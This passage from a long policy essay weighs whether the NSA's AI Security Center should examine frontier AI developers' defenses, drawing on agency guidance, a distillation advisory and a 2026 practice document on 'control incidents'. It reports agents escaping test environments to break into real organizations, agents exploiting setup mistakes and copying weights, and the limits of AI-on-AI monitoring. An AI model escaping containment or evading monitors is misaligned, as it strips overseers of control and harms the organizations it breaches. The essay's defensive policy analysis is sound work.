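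The structural risks come from connecting several agents. One agent's mistake becomes another's input, so errors can spread through the whole system. This also makes accountability harder, because investigators may be unable to tell which agent, tool or design choice was responsible.

The agencies acknowledge that much remains unsolved. The 2024 document recommended checking inputs for prompt injection, but the 2026 document describes strong input controls as only a partial fix for many common risks. The agencies conclude that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should consider whether a simpler solution would do. They also note that agents already support critical functions in defense and infrastructure. Taken literally, their advice would rule out many of those uses, but they give no plan for withdrawing them.

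### Incidents during training and testing

The document closest to a frontier developer's daily work is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from October. CAISI, the civilian testing center, probably led the work, with the NSA's center in a supporting role. The document lists CAISI as the first author, followed by the NSA's center and CISA, and the NSA wrote that its center "joins" the other agencies. However, a news summary at the top of Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) puts CISA and the NSA in the lead.

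The agencies issued the practices after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into real organizations. Johnson reports that many researchers at these companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes. The practices are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

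A significant action by an agent counts as a control incident only if nobody instructed it and it gets around the operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A control incident may not involve hacking. For example, an agent could make an unauthorized payment or move a machine. If a foreign spy tricks an agent with a prompt injection, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed, so it would not be the main cause of a control incident.

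The ten practices fall into five stages, and preparation has the most detailed technical advice. Developers should limit each agent's access to what the task requires and tell it clearly where the task ends. They should discard each computing environment after one use and restrict communication between agents to approved channels. Any network access should go through a monitored gateway, preferably with a strict list of approved addresses. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in the setup. They also ask developers to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

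Developers need to prepare their staff and procedures as well as their technical controls. Staff need agreed criteria for judging how serious an incident is and practice in responding to one. Outsiders need a way to reach the developer if one of its agents turns up in their systems. Developers should also count near-misses, in which an incident was likely but did not happen, because they may expose the same weaknesses as actual incidents. The agencies recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators.

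Developers should monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitoring system. If something goes wrong, they should collect and keep evidence, limit the damage and shut down the unwanted activity. Before restarting, they should check and strengthen the barriers around the agent. Johnson adds that senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Finally, developers should coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

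The industry may find it hardest to follow the recommendation against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because people cannot read so much data. To switch to human monitoring, the companies would need many more staff or have to run far fewer tests.

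Guidance for developers is still at an early stage. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed as future work new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST based the list on a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

### A state inside the developer's network

Suppose a state-level attacker wants the weights of the developer that sold the radar company its model, and already has a foothold in the developer's network. The attack would be harder if the developer had followed the 2024 guidance. A stolen password would not be enough to log in. To get from an office computer to the weights, the attacker would have to pass several barriers, any of which might set off an alarm. A bribed employee could not open the weight storage alone.

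States can get around all of these measures. Patching doesn't protect against a zero-day flaw, which a state can find or buy. A state can also defeat the two-person rule by recruiting two employees or taking over the system that enforces it. The 2024 guidance recommends training staff and watching for suspicious behavior, but it does not recommend background checks. Mitch and colleagues at RAND suggested vetting as one form of government help.

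Encryption leaves a larger gap, because a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model. The radar company has one server to guard, while a frontier developer runs its models on many machines around the clock, and its researchers need the weights for training and experiments. Many computers therefore hold unencrypted weights in memory at any time. The 2025 guidance recommends protecting data during processing with secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive computations. But the agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that use AI, and they don't explain how to use enclaves across a frontier training run.

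The 2024 guidance's emergency measure is to cut all incoming connections. This may stop an attacker from sending commands, but a program the attacker has already installed could still send the weights over an outgoing connection. The firewall's list of approved addresses would help prevent this. The guidance does not suggest capping how much data can leave, although a cap could make stealing a very large file slow enough for someone to notice.

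The guidance has these limits because the agencies aimed it at a different problem. It follows performance goals that the agencies describe as a minimum set of protections against the most common and damaging threats. A developer that adopted every measure would probably keep out most criminals and make a state spend more time and money, but it would still need defenses designed for its own scale and for a state as the attacker. Congress has ordered separate guidance on theft by states, and the September 2026 advisory from NSA and its partners is about Chinese companies that copy models through distillation.

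It is also hard to tell whether a developer has followed the guidance. Many measures are qualified by words like "consider" or "as feasible," and the guidance sets no threshold for compliance, so two companies with very different security could both claim to comply.

### Judging the NSA by its advice

The guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encouraged agencies and companies to review the advice on data. The 2024 document comes "as is," without warranty. A customer could make the measures binding by writing them into a contract, but the documents give the NSA no way to enforce them.

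Developers do not have to take the advice on trust, because it is public. Security engineers can examine each recommendation and follow its references to public material from NIST, Google, universities and others. If the NSA had recommended something foolish or self-serving, outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing. They can also see where politics has influenced the guidance. A passage on statistical bias in the 2025 document quotes a presidential order that government AI be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas," and engineers can decide whether that belongs in advice on data security.

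The long list of co-authors is less reassuring than it looks, because the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity centers all belong to signals intelligence agencies with the same two missions as the NSA. CISA and NIST are civilian bodies that do not break into foreign networks, so their names on a document are better evidence that it serves defenders, although their staff may not know what the NSA has left out.

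The main thing readers can't check is whether the guidance leaves something out. If the government had decided to keep a flaw in a popular server program secret, the NSA could still publish excellent general advice about patching servers. Nobody could tell from that advice that the program had a flaw with no patch.

The documents don't show much of the NSA's special knowledge either. When the 2024 guidance came out, Dave Luber, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said the agency was "uniquely positioned" to provide guidance, AI expertise and threat analysis, Intelligence Community News reported. But the guidance does not identify a foreign hacking group or describe an operation by one, and a good private security firm could have written most of it. The agency may share much more with its partners in private, since publishing what it knows about foreign hackers could expose how it found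 out. A developer considering a partnership would have to trust that it does, or ask to see a sample.

The guidance also provides little evidence of how the NSA treats confidential information, because companies can follow it without giving the agency any. The 2024 document directs American organizations to report incidents to CISA or the FBI and lists NSA addresses for feedback, general questions and services to military suppliers. The October 2026 practices include notifying the government of control incidents, and these notices could reveal weaknesses in a developer's test environment.

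## The case for letting the center examine frontier developers

A developer can learn from published advice to restrict access to its weights, but someone has to examine its network to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could get in. Those who want the NSA to do more for frontier developers include the agency's leaders, the members of Congress behind two bills for an "AI security playbook," and writers who worry about the theft of unreleased models. They have mostly asked for warnings, guidance and access to models, rather than for the center to test a company's defenses, but their arguments together make a serious case for such testing.

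### Why the NSA

The case starts with the threat from foreign hackers. According to the essay on unreleased models in The Cipher Brief, AI companies cannot deal with foreign states alone because they lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources." The essay cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose 150 percent in 2024. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, gave a similar reason for sponsoring a playbook bill. They said adversaries were racing to steal or exploit American innovation, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

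The NSA knows a lot about these attackers because it spies on them, and it has already helped counter hackers targeting a partner company's product. The government also publishes some of what it knows. The *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), which the American Hospital Association republished in August, warns of QTFY, a China-linked group that targets the military and critical infrastructure. The advisory directs readers to contacts at the FBI and the NSA.

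The NSA also breaks into well-defended foreign networks, so its staff learn which defenses slow an intruder down and which only look good in an audit. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to "red-team" the top models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses.

Private security firms can match part of what the NSA offers. They employ former government hackers and see attacks by states on their customers. But they usually see an operation only after it has reached a customer, and they cannot lawfully intercept a foreign service's communications to learn what it plans next. The NSA's advantage over the best private testers is therefore mostly its foreign intelligence. Any advantage in skill is harder to establish because nobody has published a comparison.

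Supporters also argue that the theft of a model would harm the whole country. The Cipher Brief's essay points out that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models and would probably use stolen ones too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that AI systems are beginning to speed up their own development, so American progress that reaches China could strengthen its national security apparatus. A developer whose weights were stolen would lose sales and perhaps its lead, but it would not bear the damage from attacks that a foreign military carried out with the model. It therefore has too little incentive to spend as much on security as the country would want, which gives the government a reason to provide some of the missing protection.

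VandeHei reports, for example, that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and continue it. Any resulting harm would have fallen on everyone who relies on that encryption, most of whom have no connection to the companies.

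### From warnings to an examination

Most of these arguments support giving developers warnings, and the NSA can warn a company without seeing its network. The Cipher Brief's essay recommends roughly that approach, with intelligence agencies identifying foreign operations against AI developers and quickly telling the industry about them through classified and unclassified channels. It also recommends that CISA, the NSA and the FBI publish detailed voluntary guidelines, and that the president put one agency in charge of helping the sector. The essay does not propose the NSA for that role, and its model is an Energy Department program that helps electricity companies.

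The essay does call for the government to learn much more about models that companies never intend to release. It warns that Chinese hackers could otherwise end up knowing more about the most advanced American models than US national security leaders do. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Kosiba also said the agency was engaging heavily with frontier companies (Defense One, 2026). But he was talking about models, so his remarks only indirectly support examining a company's defenses.

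A better argument for an examination is that it would let the NSA use secret intelligence to protect a developer without revealing the source. Suppose the NSA learns, by reading a foreign service's messages, that the service's hackers get into large computing clusters through a common mistake in the software that schedules jobs. A detailed public warning might show the foreign service that someone is reading its messages. A vague warning to "review cluster security" would be safer for the NSA, but the developer would hardly know where to look. An examiner who knew about the technique could check the developer's cluster for that mistake along with a hundred others and report it like any other finding, so the developer could fix it without learning how the NSA knew about it.

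An examiner can also check whether a company is right about its own security. A developer may believe that only 40 people can reach its weights, while a forgotten backup account lets 400 reach them. Intelligence about foreign hackers would not reveal that. A good private tester might find the account, though, so this argument supports examinations in general more than examinations by the NSA.

The first argument depends on the NSA being willing to use secret knowledge inside a private company. The developer's security staff would probably record what the examiner did, and could infer from it some of what the agency knew. To protect its sources, the agency might leave its most valuable techniques out of the test. The developer would then get a competent examination, but one it could have bought elsewhere.

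### Guidance against theft by states

Congress has ordered the NSA to help defend AI against theft by foreign states, but has not ordered it to examine anyone. Section 6601 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, amends the center's founding statute, section 6504. That statute did not clearly cover the theft of model weights. The center's functions now include developing guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries."

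The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), gives the NSA's director three things to identify. The first is vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially security problems specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage by states. The second is the parts of the supply chain and development process that, if an adversary got access to them, would help it catch up or give it a way to compromise AI systems. These could include weights, training methods and suppliers' equipment. The third is strategies for protecting AI systems from states' cyber operations, and for detecting, responding to and recovering from such operations.

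The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies, and may provide computing resources for this. Participation is voluntary, and the director decides whom to involve. The director must publish the guidance, but may issue it in classified or unclassified form and chooses which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it, so a classified document sent to four developers would arguably comply.

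The playbook bills were more specific. FedScoop reports that Young and Kelly's Advanced AI Security Readiness Act had a House companion from two Republicans, Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer. The House bill, H.R. 3919, directs the NSA's director to act through the AI Security Center by name. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies*, it defines the covered technologies as advanced AI systems with critical capabilities that would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. One example is a system that matches or exceeds human experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others involve offensive hacking, acting autonomously, persuasion, research and self-improvement.

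Section 6601 refers only to "advanced artificial intelligence technologies," which it does not define. A director could use that freedom to keep up with a fast-changing field, or write guidance so broad that it is of little use to the few companies with the most to lose.

The bill would also bring the NSA closer to examining developers. It would require the director to consult prominent developers and researchers through document reviews, interviews, roundtables and facility visits, and to work with a federally funded research center. It would exempt these activities from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally opens the meetings of outside advisory groups to the public. The visits are for writing a playbook, so a company would not get an assessment of its own security. But NSA staff would see how several developers protect their model weights and could base their advice on that.

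Under H.R. 3919, the director would have to send the congressional intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days and a final report within 270, with public versions. Section 6601 has no deadline. The bill also covers whether some AI systems will need so much protection that the government must be heavily involved, and it requires an analysis of a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure environment, with vetting for insider threats and help from counterintelligence. It gives the NSA no power to regulate or punish anyone.

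The Senate Intelligence Committee has since proposed more work for the center. On 21 May 2026, it approved an intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 by 14 votes to 3, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), one section would have the center run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. Another would revive the research test bed that Congress left out of section 6504, this time including tests of models before their release. Neither section, as the committee describes it, provides for testing a developer's own network.

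### Whether the guidance exists

Nearly a year after section 6601 became law, the NSA does not appear to have announced any public guidance under it. The agency's list of news about frontier models has two entries from 2026, a statement by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies in June and an advisory on distillation in September. Neither covers what Congress asked for. The list is weak evidence by itself, because it also omits the center's earlier guidance on deploying AI and securing AI data.

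The October 2026 practices on control incidents do not fill the gap either, because they deal with a developer's own AI agents, while section 6601 is about foreign states.

The guidance may be unfinished, or the NSA may have given a classified version to selected developers. The law allows either. If the NSA has shared a classified version, the companies most at risk could already be using it, but outside engineers could not check it as they can check the center's public advice.

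### The advisory on distillation

The most specific of the NSA's recent public warnings to frontier developers is the September advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), issued with CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew.

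American developers restrict the use of their models from China, so the companies need a way around the restrictions. The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations," intermediaries that pass a customer's requests to an American model and hide where the requests came from. A company can also spread its requests across the developer's own interface, cloud providers and resellers that obscure users' details. If a developer blocks one route, software switches to another. Some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. They also check the quality of the answers in case the developer has started to tamper with them.

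The agencies recommend three immediate measures. Developers should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that runs at its limit from the start. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data, though this could also harm an innocent customer who is wrongly suspected. Model developers, cloud providers and resellers should compare what they see, because a campaign spread over many routes may look harmless on each one.

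The developers already knew much of this. Lawfare notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and "jailbreaks," prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

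The agencies mainly added links between particular Chinese models and the American models used to train them. They write, for example, that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. A developer can see that someone sent its model a million strange questions, but it may not know what the sender did with the answers. One would expect intelligence to help with that. However, the agencies do not explain how they know about Moonshot AI's training data, so readers have to take the connection on trust.

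In the advisory, the agencies also write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had come out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit. The companies' own reports support the overall accusation, but the mistake shows why a developer might want to see the evidence behind the NSA's conclusions.

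The advisory has a larger weakness as an argument for letting the center examine developers. Distillation involves no break-in, and the developer already has the records of the distillers' queries, so catching them doesn't prove that the NSA can find holes in the defenses around the weights. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agrees that companies probably cannot solve the problem alone. But it suggests considering trade restrictions and sanctions against the companies responsible, which parts of the government other than the NSA impose.

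### Advice to executives and a warning about encryption

The June statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is much more general. In it, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would transform hacking within months. They advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace outdated systems, control who has access and prepare for break-ins, and acknowledged that none of these actions was new. The advice is sound, but a frontier developer's security team would already know it, and the statement does not mention protecting model weights.

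The December warning about encryption better demonstrated what the NSA knows. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. After consulting the AI companies, they had concluded that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected encryption.

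Very few organizations could have made that judgment with as much authority. The NSA has designed and broken codes for decades, and some of its knowledge of the subject is secret. VandeHei reports that the administration also asked the companies to pause this line of research, though it is unclear whether all of them did. All three companies welcomed the NSA's public warning, which came sooner than they had expected, and its technical instructions for replacing vulnerable encryption.

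The episode favors working together, because it shows that frontier developers will bring the NSA a dangerous discovery and that the agency can act on it. But the companies made the discoveries, and the NSA assessed a mathematical problem rather than inspecting anyone's network. The relationship may also become less voluntary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the rules under consideration include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial users' ability to use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.

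### Staff and a track record

The main objection to the expertise argument is that skill in attacking networks does not prove that the center can examine a developer. There is no known public record, from the NSA or any developer, of the center testing a frontier developer's defenses. The center may have done so in secret, since it does not name its partners, but other developers cannot give much weight to a test they have never heard of.

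The NSA's record with models is stronger. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The testers may be excellent, but testing models doesn't give them practice at testing a company's network. The NSA's services for military suppliers are more relevant, because they include finding systems that a company has exposed to the internet. But that search covers only what an outsider can see, so it could miss a state-level attacker who is already inside the network.

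The government has reportedly run a much tougher test on its own networks. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, as Defense One (2026) reported. This is a senator's account of a conversation, so it calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the government has recent experience of using a frontier model against networks that are supposed to be very secure, which would be useful to a developer that expects attackers to have similar models. It would also be awkward for the NSA, which helps secure classified systems and may struggle to get weaknesses fixed even if it is very good at finding them.

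The evidence is mixed on whether the center would have enough skilled staff. It can probably borrow experts from elsewhere in the agency, and VandeHei writes that tens of thousands of people work in the compound at Fort Meade. But most of them have other jobs, the agency has lost thousands of career staff, and the center would compete with intelligence and military work for the NSA's best hackers.

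The agency has also needed help from the industry. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarizing a *Financial Times* report, describes about six Anthropic engineers working on site at the NSA to apply Mythos to intelligence work. This suggests that in mid-2026 the agency was still learning how to use frontier models, though bringing in a model's builders is sensible and does not mean that the NSA lacks network experts. The agency's access to frontier models was also uncertain. Defense One reported that export controls on Anthropic that June could disrupt some of the NSA's work with the company's tools.

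The Senate committee's August report is further evidence that the center had not yet filled the need its supporters describe. More than a year and a half after Congress wrote the center into law, the committee said it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in engaging leading AI companies about foreign espionage. It proposed the center's pilot program and told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to develop a strategy for briefing developers and exchanging information with them. It also favored faster security clearances, or one-time access to classified information, for leading AI companies and researchers. Without such access, the NSA could know who was attacking a developer but not be allowed to tell anyone at the company.

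A developer could test the expertise argument. It could build a copy of part of its network without the real weights, plant some weaknesses, and invite the center and a good private firm to attack it separately. If the center found important problems that the firm missed, the developer would have a reason to consider a real examination. If both found the same problems, it could hire the firm and ask the NSA only for warnings. The trial would reveal something about how the developer builds its defenses, and the center might hold back its best techniques. But it would give the developer some direct evidence of the center's ability, which the public record does not provide.

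## The case against giving a spy agency a view of developers' defenses

Hardly anyone has argued in public about whether the center should examine a frontier developer's network, so the case against it has to draw on related criticism of the government's store of software flaws, its classified tests of AI models, and OpenAI's appointment of Nakasone to its board. Employees and customers of frontier developers seem to have said little. When the NSA announced the center, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) quoted the news without comment in *NSA AI Security Center*. Schneier's readers were more suspicious, and one hoped that companies would be wary of working too closely with the agency.

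### A map of the defenses

An examiner's knowledge of a developer's defenses would also help an intruder. The NSA could use that knowledge to break in, or someone could steal it from the agency.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, has warned about theft from Gold Eagle, the White House's new clearinghouse for software flaws. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she asked why anyone would hack a thousand organizations "when you can hit one bug jackpot." The AI Security Center's files would cover far fewer organizations, but a thief who reached them could learn how to approach every developer the center had examined.

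Government agencies lose secrets. Moussouris points out that the keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. The NSA presumably takes more care, but Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools in 2016.

A private tester also ends up with a detailed record of the defenses that could be stolen, so the risk of theft is not a reason to avoid the NSA in particular. A developer can reduce the risk by having examiners work on its computers, leave their notes there, and report to no one until it has fixed the worst problems, but it can't do much about what they remember.

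Whether the NSA would itself use the map depends partly on its motives. The agency has good reason to protect American developers because it wants their products. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools" (Defense One, 2026). The agency was already using Mythos. If China stole such a model, the NSA would lose part of its advantage, so the agency and the developer have mostly the same interest in keeping the weights secure.

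The NSA and an AI developer may disagree about how the government should use the developer's model. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which demanded early in 2026 that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic would not drop its contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the department designated the company a "supply chain risk," and a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A list of Anthropic's security weaknesses would have been useful to the department in that dispute, even if no one used it to break into the company's systems. There is no sign that the center supplied one, but a developer in a contract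 dispute with the department would have a reason to limit what examiners take back to the NSA.

Refusing the center access to models may achieve little if the government can buy or compel the same access. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the NSA is trying to buy commercial AI faster. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency also decides which models count as "covered frontier models," those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it creates a significant institutional structure, including a government-managed window for reviewing models before release.

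None of this gives the NSA a plan of a developer's network, though. A customer who buys access to a model gets its answers, and the classified tests measure how well the model can hack. The government might get the plan through legal or commercial pressure, but a company under pressure can make the government justify the demand to a judge, as the ruling on Anthropic's designation shows. A company that volunteers the plan gives up that right.

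### Flaws the agency would rather keep

When an examiner finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA must choose between disclosing it so it can be fixed and keeping it secret to exploit. Schneier (2014) described this dilemma, known as an equities conflict, in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, years before the center existed. An AI developer's network is an especially good place to find flaws worth keeping, because American and Chinese developers use much of the same open-source software to train and run their models. If an examiner found a hole in a program that delivers a model's answers to users, the same hole might exist at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which the NSA has publicly accused of copying American models. A public fix would close it at those companies too. The NSA would therefore gain more by staying silent about this flaw than about one in a program that only Americans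 use.

The evidence on how the NSA has handled flaws is mixed and mostly old. Before 2010, the agency's director decided whether to disclose a flaw by weighing what the NSA would gain and lose in intelligence, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. In November 2015, the NSA claimed to disclose more than 90 percent of the most serious flaws it found, but current and former officials said it often used them in its own attacks before disclosing them, The Japan Times (2015) reported.

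Even a high disclosure rate doesn't show how long the NSA waited before disclosing each flaw. If an examiner found a flaw in March and the agency's hackers used it until September, the NSA could then tell the vendor and count the flaw as disclosed. The developer would have been exposed for six months to anyone else who found it.

In July 2015, a leak exposed the internal workings of Hacking Team, a company that sold hacking tools to governments, including the secret software flaws those tools used. In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, Schneier argued that the NSA had probably broken into the company years earlier and so had known about the flaws without getting them fixed. That would be a serious example of the agency choosing offense over defense. But the break-in is a guess, so his argument explains why the agency might have kept quiet without showing that it did.

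The best recent evidence in the NSA's favor is its December warning about encryption. The agency told people to replace the affected methods even though its codebreakers want weaknesses in encryption. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the matter "smart, proactive thinking."

However, the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a flaw found by an examiner. VandeHei writes that the discussions with the companies had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months. The NSA also could not count on keeping the discoveries to itself, because the companies had made them and might have published them. The agency would be freer to stay silent about a flaw that only an examiner knew about.

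A developer could try to make sure that the NSA is never the only one that knows about a flaw. One of the developer's engineers could sit beside the examiner and record every test, and a written agreement could let the developer report any flaw directly to the vendor. The examiner might still notice something and not mention it, or work out the flaw later, when the engineer isn't there. But most of the flaws the tests found would reach someone who wanted them fixed.

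### Foreign customers

A developer could lose business abroad even if the center behaved perfectly, because the NSA's job includes spying on foreigners. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an AI and fundamental rights group, criticized Executive Order 14409 in June 2026 in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Hickok (2026) predicted that hardly any foreign governments would accept the NSA's certification of the AI systems they use, and that the order would push countries toward a wider choice of models. The German technology site heise online highlighted the US government's early look at new models in its headline, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

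A Danish health ministry that wants an American model to summarize patient records might learn that NSA staff have examined the network those records will pass through. The ministry might conclude that the network is unusually secure, but it might also worry that the examiners know a way in or left one behind. Intelligence agencies have weakened products they vouched for, so the worry is reasonable, and the ministry can't investigate it. A cautious official could buy from a European company instead. The ministry could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers so that the records never reach the developer's network.

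The center's secrecy makes this harder for every American developer. Because the NSA doesn't name its partners, a customer worried about such partnerships may suspect any of the companies, including those that turned the center down. A company could announce that it had refused, but would struggle to prove it.

Hickok's claim is a forecast without sales figures, so how much business is at stake is unclear. Foreign customers also have a more immediate complaint that has little to do with the NSA's center. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Hickok argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend heavily on models that somebody can cut off overnight. A company that left Anthropic for that reason would have left even if the NSA had never seen Anthropic's network.

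Some allies may not mind the connection. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute. But Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, and the Danish ministry would be outside that arrangement.

The US government also has a reason to avoid scaring customers away. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The White House had also left open-weight models out of its voluntary security testing. A scandal over NSA examiners would damage that effort. It is less clear how much that risk would restrain the NSA, because the agency would get the intelligence while the companies lost the sales.

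### Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI met this kind of distrust in June 2024, when it appointed Nakasone to its board a few months after he retired from the NSA. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," Snowden wrote on X. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth," according to Fortune (2024). He also said the company had "gone full mask-off," according to the full post reproduced by The Decoder.

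Snowden inferred a betrayal from Nakasone's career and did not point to anything that Nakasone or OpenAI had done with anyone's data. That career also supports a more innocent explanation for the appointment, since a company that expects foreign spies might well want a director who knows how they work. Snowden's post is better evidence of the risk to a company's reputation, because the appointment alone led the NSA's best-known critic to tell the public to avoid OpenAI. It is unclear whether many customers listened.

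Nakasone still seems to hold the seat. In about August 2026, Inside Philanthropy included him in a profile of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have announced his departure since.

The appointment also put him on OpenAI's new safety and security committee. In 2024 the committee's job was to advise the full board on "critical safety and security decisions," according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Inside Philanthropy now says it can require fixes to a model or delay its release. Nakasone announced the center, and if he is still on the committee, he would have a say in whether OpenAI gives it access. He could probably judge the NSA's offer better than anyone else there, but other developers should not treat OpenAI's approval of the center as an independent recommendation.

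OpenAI has continued to recruit from government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at CAISI, joined the same committee in September 2026. OpenAI said it hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, in November to advise it on national security. People also move from AI developers to government, at least temporarily, as the Anthropic engineers who worked at the NSA did.

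These ties probably make both sides more willing to cooperate. They may protect a company, because an official who hopes to work there later has a reason not to betray its trust. The same official might be slow to report that the company's security is poor. None of the appointments is evidence that a company's secrets reached the NSA's intelligence collectors.

### Misuse that nobody would see

If the NSA misused an examiner's findings, the developer would probably never find out. Years of apparently good behavior by the agency should therefore reassure the developer only a little.

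A year without any discovered misuse is weak evidence that the NSA can be trusted if misuse would probably stay secret. A developer might start with an estimate of 20 percent for the chance that the NSA would misuse what it learned. If misuse had an 80 percent chance of being discovered within a year, one year without a discovery would lower that estimate to about 5 percent. If the chance of discovery were only 5 percent a year, one such year would lower the estimate to 19 percent, and ten would lower it only to 13 percent. The starting numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on how likely misuse is to be discovered.

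The calculation doesn't show that the agency has done anything wrong. An honest agency would also have a quiet year, and there is no public evidence that the center has misused a partner's information.

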